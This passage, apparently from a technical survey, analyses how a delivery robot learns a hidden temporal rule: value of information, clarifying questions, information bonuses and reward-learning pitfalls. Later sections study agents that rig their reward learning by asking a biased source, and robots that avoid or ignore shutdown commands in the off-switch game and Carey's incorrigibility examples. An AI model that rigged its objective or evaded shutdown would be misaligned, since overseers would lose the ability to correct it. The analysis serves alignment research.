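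Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to earlier work arguing that a robot which expects to be taught is more sensitive to errors in its model of the human. They argue that such a robot gives the human more control even if the model is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what she does. This is true in the block example, where the naive robot never builds the wide shape. But the robot's greater responsiveness has a price. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time. The naive robot always builds the tall one and is right 80% of the time. If people aren't teaching, half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot that expects teaching gets them wrong. It is then right only 60% of the time. At this prior, it does better than the naive robot only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape are teaching. (These figures follow from the example's definitions.)

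A more basic objection is that the human may not know what she wants. According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, standard CIRL assumes a human who knows the reward function and acts optimally. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) points out that methods which assume near-optimal behaviour can fail when people are still learning their preferences. In its model, a robot helps a human who repeatedly chooses between options and finds out how much she likes each one. In the delivery example, the human could be a new employee who has heard two versions of the rule. Stopping at the desk would then show what she currently believes, or perhaps just that she is trying something out.

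### When nobody shares the objective

The new employee at least wants the robot to obey the rule, but the hidden-formula POMDP doesn't require anyone who does. It needs only a likelihood for each piece of evidence, from any source. If the robot learns the rule from a worn sign at the entrance, or from a gate that charges a penalty when it takes a forbidden route, there is no second player. The robot should allow for missing letters when it reads the sign, but it has no reason to treat the sign's appearance as a strategic choice.

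A case with a person in it is easier to get wrong. An office's delivery rule may belong to the company and not to anyone the robot meets. If a courier follows the rule because her manager insists on it, her behavior is useful evidence, but she doesn't share the robot's objective and has no particular reason to teach it. If she skips the desk when she is late, a robot that treats her as a teacher will become nearly certain that A is false. It would be safer to model her as someone with her own goals who usually follows the rule.

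Sometimes the person present would benefit if the robot broke the rule. Rule B might exist because the clerk at the desk must not see the package. Suppose B has probability 0.7 and A has 0.3, and the clerk waves the robot over. If the robot treats her as a partner whose signals are right 90% of the time, the probability of A rises to 0.79 and the robot goes to the desk. But if she would have waved under either rule, the probability of A should have stayed at 0.3. Going via the desk is then worth 0.25 on average, and going straight to the recipient is worth 0.70.

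## When does it pay the agent to learn the rule?

Suppose the delivery robot gives rule A a probability of 0.7 and rule B a probability of 0.3, and can phone the recipient before it sets off. Unlike the clerk at the desk, she has no reason to mislead it, and her answer is right 90% of the time whichever rule is true. If the robot doesn't call, its best plan is to go via the desk, which is worth 0.65. If it calls, it can follow her answer:

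- With probability 0.66 she says "A". The robot goes via the desk, and its expected payoff is now 0.905.
- With probability 0.34 she says "B". The robot goes straight to her, and its expected payoff is 0.794.

The average payoff after calling is $0.66 \times 0.905 + 0.34 \times 0.794 \approx 0.867$, compared with 0.65 without calling, so the call is worth up to 0.217. With a penalty of 0.1 for calling, the robot can still expect 0.767, so it should call. The robot gets no reward for knowing the rule itself, so calling helps only because it leads to better deliveries.

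The value of the call depends on what the robot already believes. If the probability of A is above about 0.91, the robot goes via the desk even after hearing "B", and if it is below about 0.11, the robot goes straight to the recipient even after hearing "A". The call has no value in either case. Its value is highest, at 0.399, when the probability of A is 0.525 and the two routes are equally good. If the call carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot should call when the probability of A is between about 0.21 and 0.81.

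### Why free evidence can't lower the expected payoff

In the notation of the belief-augmented product, the value of information from a question is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(s,\mathbf{q},\beta)=\sum_o P(o\mid\beta)\,V(s,\mathbf{q},\beta^{o})-V(s,\mathbf{q},\beta)$$

where $o$ ranges over the possible answers. To see why this is never negative, take any fixed plan and write $\alpha$ for its vector, which lists the plan's expected payoff under each candidate rule. Its expected payoff under a belief is $\alpha\cdot\beta=\sum_i\alpha_i\beta(i)$, which is linear in $\beta$. The beliefs after the possible answers average out to the belief before the question, so a robot that asks and then ignores the answer expects exactly what it expected before. A robot that listens can still choose to ignore the answer, so it can't do worse:

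$$\sum_o P(o\mid\beta)\max_{\alpha}\,\alpha\cdot\beta^{o}\;\ge\;\max_{\alpha}\sum_o P(o\mid\beta)\,\alpha\cdot\beta^{o}=\max_{\alpha}\,\alpha\cdot\beta$$

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the V-shaped value function. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves it for assistants with ordinary rewards and traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The result carries over to temporal formulas because, once the state includes the automata, every plan has one expected payoff per formula. This extension is an inference, not a result from the 2026 paper.

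The argument assumes that answers arrive with the probabilities the robot's model predicts, and that the robot's score depends on the true formula. The guarantee can fail if either assumption is wrong. Asking must also leave the robot's options unchanged, which isn't the case if, for example, a phone call lasts until the office closes. Finally, the robot must be able to change its plan. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that an agent gains nothing from asking if it acts the same way whatever it hears.

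The two sides are equal exactly when one plan is best after every possible answer. A question therefore has value only if at least one answer would change what the robot does.

An assistant built on a language model can't compare every plan, so it samples a few and picks the best of them. It may therefore receive a useful answer and still miss the best plan given that answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that if each of $K$ samples comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan with probability at least $1-\delta$, and payoffs span a range $D$, the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon+(D-\varepsilon)\delta^K$. In the delivery example, $D$ is 1.05. A sampler that proposes the right route half the time has an expected loss of up to 0.53 with one sample, but at most 0.13 with three, which is less than the 0.217 that the call is worth.

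### When no answer would change the plan

The table gives the value of calling the recipient in several situations. In each row, the first rule listed has probability 0.7 and the second has 0.3.

| Candidates | Where the robot is | Best payoff without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of a 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | At the start | 0.65 | 0.315 | 0.217 |
| A or B | At the desk | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
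| A or C | At the start | 0.95 | 0.015 | 0 |
| A or C | At the desk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C | At the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the rule is either A or C, the robot already has a plan that satisfies both. The call can only help it skip an unnecessary detour, which would save 0.05 with probability 0.3. A recipient who is right 90% of the time isn't reliable enough for even that. If she says "C", the probability of A is still 0.206, and the robot should skip the desk only when that probability is below 0.05. Her answer would help only if she were right more than about 97.8% of the time.

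The robot has the right model and the right objective here, yet it is indifferent to learning its own rule. This is sensible for one delivery, but it may not be what the designer expected from a robot that is "uncertain about its objective". Learning the rule becomes valuable again if hedging carries a large penalty or the answer applies to more than one run. If the lift breaks and the detour penalty is 0.4, a perfect answer is worth 0.12. If the robot has 20 deliveries to make under the same rule, a perfect answer before the first one is worth 0.30.

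In the second row of the table, the robot is at the desk and is exactly as unsure between A and B as it was at the start. It will fail with probability 0.3, but B can no longer be satisfied, so delivering is the only sensible action whatever the call would reveal. The value of the call has therefore dropped from 0.217 a moment earlier to zero.

In general, the value of a question depends on the automaton states $\mathbf{q}$ as well as on the belief. A question is useful only before the relevant irreversible step, which here occurs where the two routes leave their shared corridor. A designer doesn't need to program this deadline separately because the Bellman equation accounts for it. Calling first has a value of 0.767, while walking to the desk has a value of 0.65, which already reflects that a later call would be useless.

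### Waiting for a rule that will arrive anyway

Sometimes the agent can't ask, but knows that somebody will eventually tell it the objective. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed-specification assistance game. The human reveals the true reward function at a random time, and the agent can't make that happen sooner or learn anything about the function before then. One of their examples is a driver without a passenger, who does best to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

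Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should trade off two quantities. One is the reward it can expect before the announcement, averaged over the possible reward functions. The other is how well it will be able to pursue whichever objective turns out to be true. If the announcement comes with a fixed probability $\rho$ at every step, the agent can act optimally until then by solving an ordinary MDP with discount factor $(1-\rho)\gamma$ and reward

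$$R'(s)=(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the best value achievable from $s$ for an agent that knows the reward function is $R$. The planner needs no belief in the state, because the belief stays at the prior until it jumps to certainty.

Their rewards depend only on the current state, so for temporal rules the state must include the automata. This extension is an inference. The last term then measures which rules the robot could still satisfy. With A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, it averages 0.965 in the shared corridor and 0.70 at the desk.

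Suppose the recipient will call with the true rule at some point, and each step of waiting multiplies the final reward by 0.99. If we ignore travel time, waiting in the corridor is better than leaving for the desk at once when the chance of a call exceeds about 2% per step. A robot standing still with a package could look faulty to anyone who doesn't know it is expecting a call. If the rule could be either A or C, the robot should leave immediately unless waiting reduces the reward by almost nothing, since the detour is safe under both rules.

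Turner and colleagues use the game to explain methods that discourage side effects, such as pushing a crate into a corner where the agent can't retrieve it. Under their assumptions, an agent avoids such steps because it might later learn that they were mistakes. Visiting the desk when the rule might be B is the same kind of step, but it damages an automaton state and doesn't change the building.

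### Which rules can the agent tell apart?

Evidence about runs can distinguish two rules only if some trace satisfies one and violates the other. For A and C, any direct delivery is such a trace. But if the only corridor to the recipient led past the desk, every delivery would satisfy both rules or neither, so neither a courier's behaviour nor a verdict on a real run could distinguish them. The robot would lose nothing by not knowing which rule applied, at least while that corridor remained the only route.

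In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) build a learner for LTLf on this principle. It lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far and picks one as its hypothesis. It then searches for a shortest trace on which the hypothesis and a rival formula disagree, in effect by running the two side by side. The teacher says whether that trace is acceptable, and either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without asking the teacher.

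They tested this on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher who never makes a mistake. For 20 targets the learner could ask about any sequence of events. For the other 16 it could ask only about sequences that were possible in a particular environment, such as a simulated office or taxi. When it compared all rivals, it identified the target in every run:

| | Any trace | Feasible traces only |
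|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Mean number of labelled traces | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Mean number beyond the initial sample of ten | 6.2 | 2.5 |

These numbers are small for a search through up to 5.1 million candidate formulas, but the learner needed a bound on the target's size, and the experiment set that bound just one above the true size. Restricting the questions to feasible traces reduced their number partly because the learner had less to find out. In the taxi environment, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then deliver" are equivalent, because a taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. The learner therefore succeeds in an environment if it finds a formula that agrees with the target on every feasible trace.

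The learner was less reliable when it stopped after comparing only three rivals. It then identified the target in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments, depending on the order in which it considered the rivals. In environments, 300 random test runs exposed only 21 of its 135 wrong hypotheses. Roy and Huang estimate that the rest disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs.

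A tiny rate of disagreement between two rules on random behaviour is weak evidence of how an optimising agent will fare, because a planner doesn't choose its runs at random. If the robot wrongly believes C when the rule is A, it will deliberately produce exactly the runs on which the two differ, because those runs let it skip the detour.

The teacher can also give hints, for example that something happens in the wrong order. When the learner used correct hints to narrow its search, it needed up to 16% fewer answers. Incorrect hints did no harm if the learner used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first. If it used them to exclude formulas, success fell to between 54% and 74%, because this can give the true rule a probability of zero.

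A learner that watches an expert faces a similar identification problem. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from the behaviour of an expert that is optimal apart from some deliberate randomness. The learner sees the labels but neither the rewards nor the machine's state. If the expert behaves differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. A solver then looks for the smallest machine that assigns different states to the two histories in every such pair.

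For example, under rule A, a courier at the fork turns towards the desk if she hasn't been there and towards the recipient if she has. Under C she behaves the same way in both cases, so the machine doesn't need to record whether she has visited the desk. The method can recover the true machine only up to what Shehab and colleagues call policy equivalence. Two machines are equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in this environment, even if they would lead to different behaviour in another building.

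A follow-up, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), also removes the labels, so the learner has to work out which places matter. It proves that histories longer than $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no constraints beyond those given by histories of that length, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of world states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a building with 20 locations and a machine with up to four states, that length is 320 steps. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so the active version of the method requests extensions of particular trajectories instead of collecting every history.

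All these methods try to identify the rule as far as the environment allows, but the delivery robot often needs to know less. Suppose A, B and C are all possible, and the recipient truthfully answers the question "may I come straight to you?" If she says no, the rule is A. If she says yes, it could be B or C, but the direct route is best under both. This one answer therefore lets the robot get the same reward as it would if it knew the rule. Roy and Huang's learner would also ask about a run via the desk, to separate B from C, but the answer would not increase this robot's reward.

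### How recent assistants choose between asking and acting

Several systems from 2026 decide whether to ask a question by estimating the answer's value. The hidden item is not a temporal formula in any of them, so they are evidence about the decision method but not about learning rules.

*MIGU*, the instruction-following system described earlier, has the simplest version. It assumes that the user will answer its yes-or-no question correctly and that it will then execute the most probable candidate, and it subtracts a penalty for asking. In one trial, the two leading candidates for "the bottle" had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are about 0.57 and 0.43, so a question that separated them was worth 0.43 times the reward for success, before the penalty.

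Across eight tasks, each repeated three times, planning succeeded in 20 of 24 trials (83.3%) without clarification and 22 of 24 (91.7%) with it. A difference of two trials is too small to measure the benefit with any precision.

This calculation undervalues acting when rules overlap. For rules A and C with these two probabilities, it would again give the question a value of 0.43, but the correct value is 0.02.

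REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, comes closer to what temporal rules require, because it scores each proposed action against every hypothesis about what the user wants. In the question-answering tests, a language model proposes five hypotheses and rates how well each fits the conversation. The system then drafts five questions, simulates the user's reply to each under every hypothesis, and estimates how good its response would be after each reply. It asks the best question only if the estimated improvement over responding now outweighs the effort of reading and answering the question.

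One test used a simulated household with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The second is the closest any of these systems comes to a temporal rule, because it concerns the order of events. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

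In this test, REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking. Asking first guarantees that it never asks too late, but it may ask about steps that turn out not to matter.

The other test used ambiguous factual questions, and one variant let users correct a wrong answer. In that variant, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, using a total of 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation in one configuration. A version that sought to reduce uncertainty used 6.9 at its most accurate and scored almost the same. Relying on corrections is reasonable when a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds. Under rule B, a correction that arrives when the robot reaches the desk is useless, and a planner with automata in its state would account for this.

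The evidence is limited because language models played the users and graded most of the answers. Scores on the factual questions also varied little, from 0.50–0.56 for a model that never asked to about 0.62 for one that had seen the correct answer. With the smallest model, REVOIR's best score was 0.55 when its first answer was final and 0.57 when users could correct it, so its advantage there was mainly that it asked less.

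*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Cherep et al., 2026) trains a model to ask good questions instead of calculating the value of each one. The model gets a detailed description of a picture with 1 to 15 details hidden, and it can question a simulated user who knows the whole description. The reward is the share of hidden details that appear in the model's final description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the trained model did no better than the untrained one (13.6% against 14.8%), so it had learned to ask useful questions and not just to guess the hidden details.

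In a study with 76 people, each participant tried to reproduce a picture with the help of both models. Participants produced closer matches with the trained model while answering fewer questions, an average of 2.81 per picture instead of 4.90. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

When the trained models could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training had always fixed the number of questions in advance or let the user end the conversation, so presumably the models never learned how much one more question was worth. Choosing a good question and knowing when to stop seem to be separate skills, and the value-of-information calculation covers both.

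The reward in this experiment also suits pictures better than rules, because a picture with 78% of the right details is fairly good, but a run that satisfies four of a rule's five clauses has still broken the rule. If a model recovered each of five hidden clauses independently with probability 0.78, it would recover the whole rule only 29% of the time, although a plan that ignores a clause may still satisfy it by luck.

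### Looking further than one question ahead

*MIGU* allows only one question, and REVOIR estimates each question's value as if the assistant will act immediately after the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their estimate "myopic" and accept this because exact planning over the whole conversation is intractable when the hypotheses are sentences.

One-step estimates can be badly wrong when evidence is weak. Suppose A again has probability 0.7, but the recipient's answers are right only two times out of three. Like the equally unreliable remark considered earlier, a single answer can't change the route, so the one-step value of asking is zero. But two "B" answers with independent errors would lower the probability of A to 0.37, and the robot would then go straight to her. With no penalty for asking, the two answers together have a value of 0.066. If asking carries any penalty, a one-step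 planner won't ask the first question and will miss this gain. M R and colleagues also note that a question may be valuable only because it makes later questions useful.

With the original 90% answers at a cost of 0.1 each, the mistake is smaller. After hearing "B", the one-step planner values a second call at 0.787 and acting at once at 0.794, so it goes straight to the recipient. A full POMDP planner sees that if the second answer contradicts the first, it can call a third time, and it finds that calling again is worth 0.820. Its policy is to go via the desk as soon as the "A" answers are one ahead, and to go straight to the recipient once the "B" answers are two ahead. From the start this is worth 0.776, compared with 0.767 for a single call. (Both figures assume that her errors are independent.)

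Full planning also lets the agent do part of the task before asking, an option that a choice between "ask" and "act" leaves out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR isn't designed to mix questions freely with actions that leave the task unfinished. The delivery robot would benefit from doing so. If one delivery in five is cancelled before the robot reaches the fork, waiting until then to call avoids a fifth of the calls. An exact planner can work this out when there are two or three candidate rules and a small joint automaton, but not when the hypotheses are in free text. One-step estimates are then a reasonable substitute, as long as a single good answer is usually enough.

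### Paying the agent for information

Designers sometimes add a bonus for reducing uncertainty, usually proportional to the expected drop in entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that their method, REVOIR, reduces to this approach if they replace the task reward with the logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the user's true intent. When they tested that version on the ambiguous questions, using the smallest model and users who couldn't correct an answer, it asked up to nine questions per conversation and its score never reached 0.54, while REVOIR reached 0.55 with 5.6 questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, the versions that targeted uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar accuracy.

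In the delivery example, no single bonus per bit can match the value of every question. Asking the 90% recipient whether the rule is A or B reduces entropy by about 0.46 bits and is worth 0.217. Asking whether it is A or C, or asking about A or B after the robot has reached the desk, reduces entropy by the same amount but is worth zero.

A large enough bonus can also make the robot break the rule in order to learn it. Suppose A now has probability 0.3 and B has 0.7, and a notice on the desk states the true rule. Going straight to the recipient is worth 0.70. Going to the desk is worth 0.25, and the notice doesn't raise this value because the robot has no decisions left to make by the time it can read it. But reading the notice removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the bonus is more than about 0.51 per bit, the robot goes to the desk, where it will probably learn that going there broke the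 rule.

A bonus for information gain makes more sense inside a planner that can't look far enough ahead. When answers are right two times out of three, the first answer has zero one-step value but positive information gain, so a small bonus would get the robot to start asking. The planner should use the bonus only to decide which plans to explore, and then choose between those plans by their value under the candidate rules.

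## What can distort the agent's incentive to learn the rule?

An information bonus rewards the robot for something other than obeying the true rule. A robot can also have the wrong incentive without a bonus. Free evidence is guaranteed not to lower the expected payoff only if the score depends on the true formula and the model of the evidence is correct. Ordinary designs can fail to meet either condition. In the examples below, A has probability 0.7, B has probability 0.3, and the recipient's answers are right 90% of the time, unless stated otherwise.

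### Scoring the run by the final belief

A designer who never finds out the true rule can't score a run by it. The obvious substitute is the robot's final belief, $\beta_T$. One way to use it is to add up the probabilities of all the rules that the trace satisfies. If the robot's model is right, the average score doesn't change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \beta_T(i)\,[\tau\models\varphi_i]\Big]=P(\tau \text{ satisfies the true formula})$$

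Here $[\tau\models\varphi_i]$ is 1 if the trace satisfies formula $i$ and 0 otherwise. The equation holds because $\beta_T(i)$ is the probability that formula $i$ is the true specification, given everything the robot has seen. With the detour penalty subtracted, calling the recipient is still worth 0.867 and not calling 0.65.

Suppose the designer instead checks whether the run satisfied whichever rule is most probable at the end. If the robot doesn't call, A remains the most probable rule, so the robot goes via the desk and always scores 0.95. A robot that calls and follows the answer also always satisfies the rule that is most probable at the end. It scores 0.95 after hearing "A" and 1 after hearing "B", an average of 0.967. Calling therefore raises the average score by only 0.017, because the robot makes fewer detours. If calling carries the same penalty of 0.1 as before, a robot that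 calls scores 0.867 on average and one that doesn't scores 0.95. The robot therefore doesn't call and obeys the true rule 70% of the time, although calling would have raised this to 90%.

The score leaves out most of the call's value, even at the belief where the call is worth most. When A has probability 0.525, a free call is worth 0.399 but raises the score by only 0.024.

If the office can establish the true rule for even a random sample of runs, it can score those runs by that rule without using the belief. Otherwise the probability-weighted sum is the safer choice, but the belief used for scoring must agree with the model used for planning. Suppose a porter in the lobby answers "B" to everyone. The planner's model accounts for this, but the scoring module treats every answer as independent and 90% reliable. Asking the porter once raises the module's probability of B to 0.794, and asking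 three times raises it to 0.997. The robot can then go straight to the recipient and score almost 1, while obeying the true rule 30% of the time.

### Letting the agent choose the rule

The porter has even more influence if the designer defines the rule as whatever answer the robot receives. The robot scores 0.967 on average if it asks the recipient and obeys her answer, but if it asks the porter, the rule becomes B and direct delivery scores 1. The robot therefore asks the porter, even though the office intended rule B only 30% of the time.

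*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines this problem for agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. Each reward function assigns a number to a complete history, so it can represent a temporal formula without an automaton. A learning process $\rho$ gives a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ to each reward function $R$ after each complete history $h$. The agent maximises its expected reward under whichever function it ends up with.

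To test for rigging, take a policy $\pi$ and average the reward functions that it leads to:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, from every point in the run, and riggable otherwise. The delivery example is riggable because asking the porter gives the reward function for B, while asking the recipient gives a mixture of 0.66 A and 0.34 B.

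A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it to discover those facts. Formally, there must be a distribution $\eta$ over reward functions for each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still exploit an unriggable process that it can influence. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent nevertheless makes the swap, because losing a game deliberately is easier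 than winning one.

They also prove a partial converse. If the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But the counterpart can have reward functions that nobody intended. In their running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the answer of whichever parent is asked first. If the parents' answers are independent and each career is equally likely, the process is unriggable. In the uninfluenceable counterpart, when both parents would say "banker", the child's reward is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

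A riggable process can make an agent accept a worse result under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the porter is the only person in the building and talking to him carries a penalty of 0.3. If the robot asks nobody, the designer scores its run by the prior, so its best score is 0.65. If it asks the porter and goes straight to the recipient, it scores 0.70. Going straight there without asking would have earned 0.3 more under A and 0.3 more under B. According to Armstrong and colleagues, an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead an optimal agent to make one. (The relabelling has to preserve weighted averages.)

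In one experiment, agents learned on a small grid containing a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, the agent could predict that its mother would say "banker", but the learning process counted her answer only if the agent asked. It therefore walked to her and back before taking the money, and earned 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have earned by going straight to the money. In another version, the parents' answers were independent, and the agent asked its father because he was nearer. When scored with the mother's answer as the correct one, it earned 2.45 on average, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked her.

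### What a fixed formula requires

Treating the true formula as hidden state prevents rigging because nature draws the index $i$ before the run and no action changes it. In the notation above, the environment includes $i$, and $\eta$ gives probability 1 to the payoff for formula $i$. The robot's belief then has the form that the definition of uninfluenceable learning requires. This is an inference from the definitions, since Armstrong and colleagues don't consider hidden formulas.

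The porter answers "B" with probability 1 under either rule, so his answer leaves the probability of A at 0.7 and the robot gains nothing by asking him. This protection comes partly from the observation model $Z$, which must describe how each piece of evidence depends on the rule for every way the robot might obtain it.

A leading question can mislead the robot if its observation model ignores the effect of the wording. Suppose the robot asks "you'd like me to come straight to you, wouldn't you?", and the recipient says yes with probability 0.95 if the rule is B and 0.6 if it is A. With a correct observation model, a "yes" lowers the probability of A only to 0.60. The robot goes via the desk whatever she says, so it has no reason to ask the question this way. If the observation model treats this like any other question, a "yes" lowers the probability of A to 0.206. The robot then goes straight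 to her after every "yes" and obeys the true rule 56.5% of the time.

When the objective depends on what somebody will say, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining it counterfactually. An instruction to maximise "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" is riggable, because the agent can write in the envelope itself. The instruction becomes uninfluenceable if it refers instead to the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its objective by doing so. The delivery robot's rule could be what the recipient would have said if no robot had contacted her.

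Making the learning process unriggable reduces its flexibility. They warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking". If an office changes its delivery rule by announcing a new one, the robot has a reason to care which rule is announced. A hidden index that never changes can't represent such a change, or a person who hasn't made up her mind.

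### Trusting a source too much

Suppose the recipient's answers are right only 60% of the time, but the robot believes they are right 90% of the time. If it calls and follows her answer, it obeys the true rule 60% of the time, compared with 70% if it goes via the desk without calling. The robot expects the call to raise its average payoff by 0.217, but the call lowers it by 0.077, from 0.65 to 0.573. Following a single answer is harmful whenever her true reliability is below about 68%.

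Underestimating the recipient's accuracy is a milder mistake than overestimating it. If the recipient is right 90% of the time but the robot assumes 60%, one answer can't change the robot's route. The robot misses the 0.217 gain but still gets the 0.65 it expected.

A designer can estimate how reliable a person's answers are from past calls for which the true rule later became known. Without such records, the designer can add the person's reliability to the hidden state, which helps when the robot asks repeated questions but does little when it calls only once.

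### When the true rule is missing from the list

Suppose that the true rule is neither A nor B. Couriers must sign packages out at a mail room, and 70% of them pass the desk on the way there. The robot's observation model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a courier passing the desk under A and 0.1 under B. After ten couriers, seven of whom passed the desk, the probability of A is 0.9999. The recipient would have to say "B" five times in a row before the robot changed its route. After a hundred couriers, 70 of whom passed the desk, she would have to say it 41 times.

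Bayes' rule favours whichever candidate predicts the evidence best, even if all of them predict it badly. If the recipient says "go to the mail room", the robot may have no likelihood for that answer.

One remedy is to add a "none of these" candidate. Suppose it starts at probability 0.05 and predicts that each courier passes the desk with probability 0.5. Its probability rises to 0.13 after the ten couriers and to 0.99 after the hundred, because A predicts that fewer couriers would avoid the desk. This candidate gives the robot no rule to follow, so the designer also has to specify what the robot should do when it becomes likely. Stopping and asking for help would be reasonable.

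### Will the robot obey a command to stop?

Some AI safety researchers hoped that uncertainty about the objective would make a machine accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to take an action worth $U_a$ to a human. The robot doesn't know $U_a$, but the human does. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Write $\pi^H(U_a)$ for the probability that she lets it go ahead. The incentive to wait is

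$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U_a)\,U_a\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U_a],0\}$$

If she is rational, she stops the robot exactly when $U_a$ is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is then never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that the value of information is never negative, since the robot learns from her decision whether the action is worth taking.

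In the delivery example, suppose the robot proposes a detour via the desk, and the recipient knows the rule. The detour is worth 0.95 under A and −0.05 under B. Acting at once is worth 0.65 and waiting for her response is worth $0.7\times0.95=0.665$, so $\Delta$ is only 0.015. It is small because stopping the robot just avoids the detour penalty. If breaking rule B also did harm worth −1, $\Delta$ would be 0.315. For waiting to help, she must stop the robot before it reaches the desk.

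The incentive can disappear if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.597 and the robot prefers to go at once. With the extra harm under B, waiting is still better by 0.217. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\Big]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

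$C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow the true value closely. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example of a robot that shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to wait, but it also lowers the value of its work. In the simulations in "The Off-Switch Game", this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The paper also notes that the human's decision is the only source of information in this game. If there were others, the robot might disable the off switch, learn what it needed elsewhere and then decide. The delivery robot does have other sources, such as couriers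 and signs.

### Carey's objection

A robot that obeys a stop command because the command is evidence will ignore it if the robot's model leads it to misinterpret that evidence. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with small games. A parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action gives a reward of $2-52\theta$ and the other gives 1. With probability 0.1, a programming mistake flips a sign, so the robot believes the first action gives $2+52\theta$. That action then looks better whatever $\theta$ is, so no instruction can change the robot's choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and $\theta=1$, the reward is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome gives more than 2, so the human's expected reward is negative whatever she does.

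Carey then tries to repair the game with a shutdown command:

- If the robot decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty version ignores the command and the expected loss remains.
- If the designer hard-codes obedience, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the command works, the faulty version does so.
- If the designer adds a large reward for shutting down, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gets 0.
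- If shutting down pays whatever the robot expected to earn by continuing from that state, the result depends on a detail. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the command carries a small cost, but avoids it if there is a small benefit.

The same kind of mistake is easy to make with a formula. Suppose a sign error turns the clause $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ in rule B into $\neg\mathsf{G}\neg b$, which requires a visit to the desk. The detour now appears to satisfy both candidates, so the robot values it at 0.95 and values every question at zero. If the recipient convinces it that the rule is B, it goes to the desk with complete confidence. Its uncertainty about which formula is true doesn't prevent this error, because neither formula in its list expresses the intended rule B.

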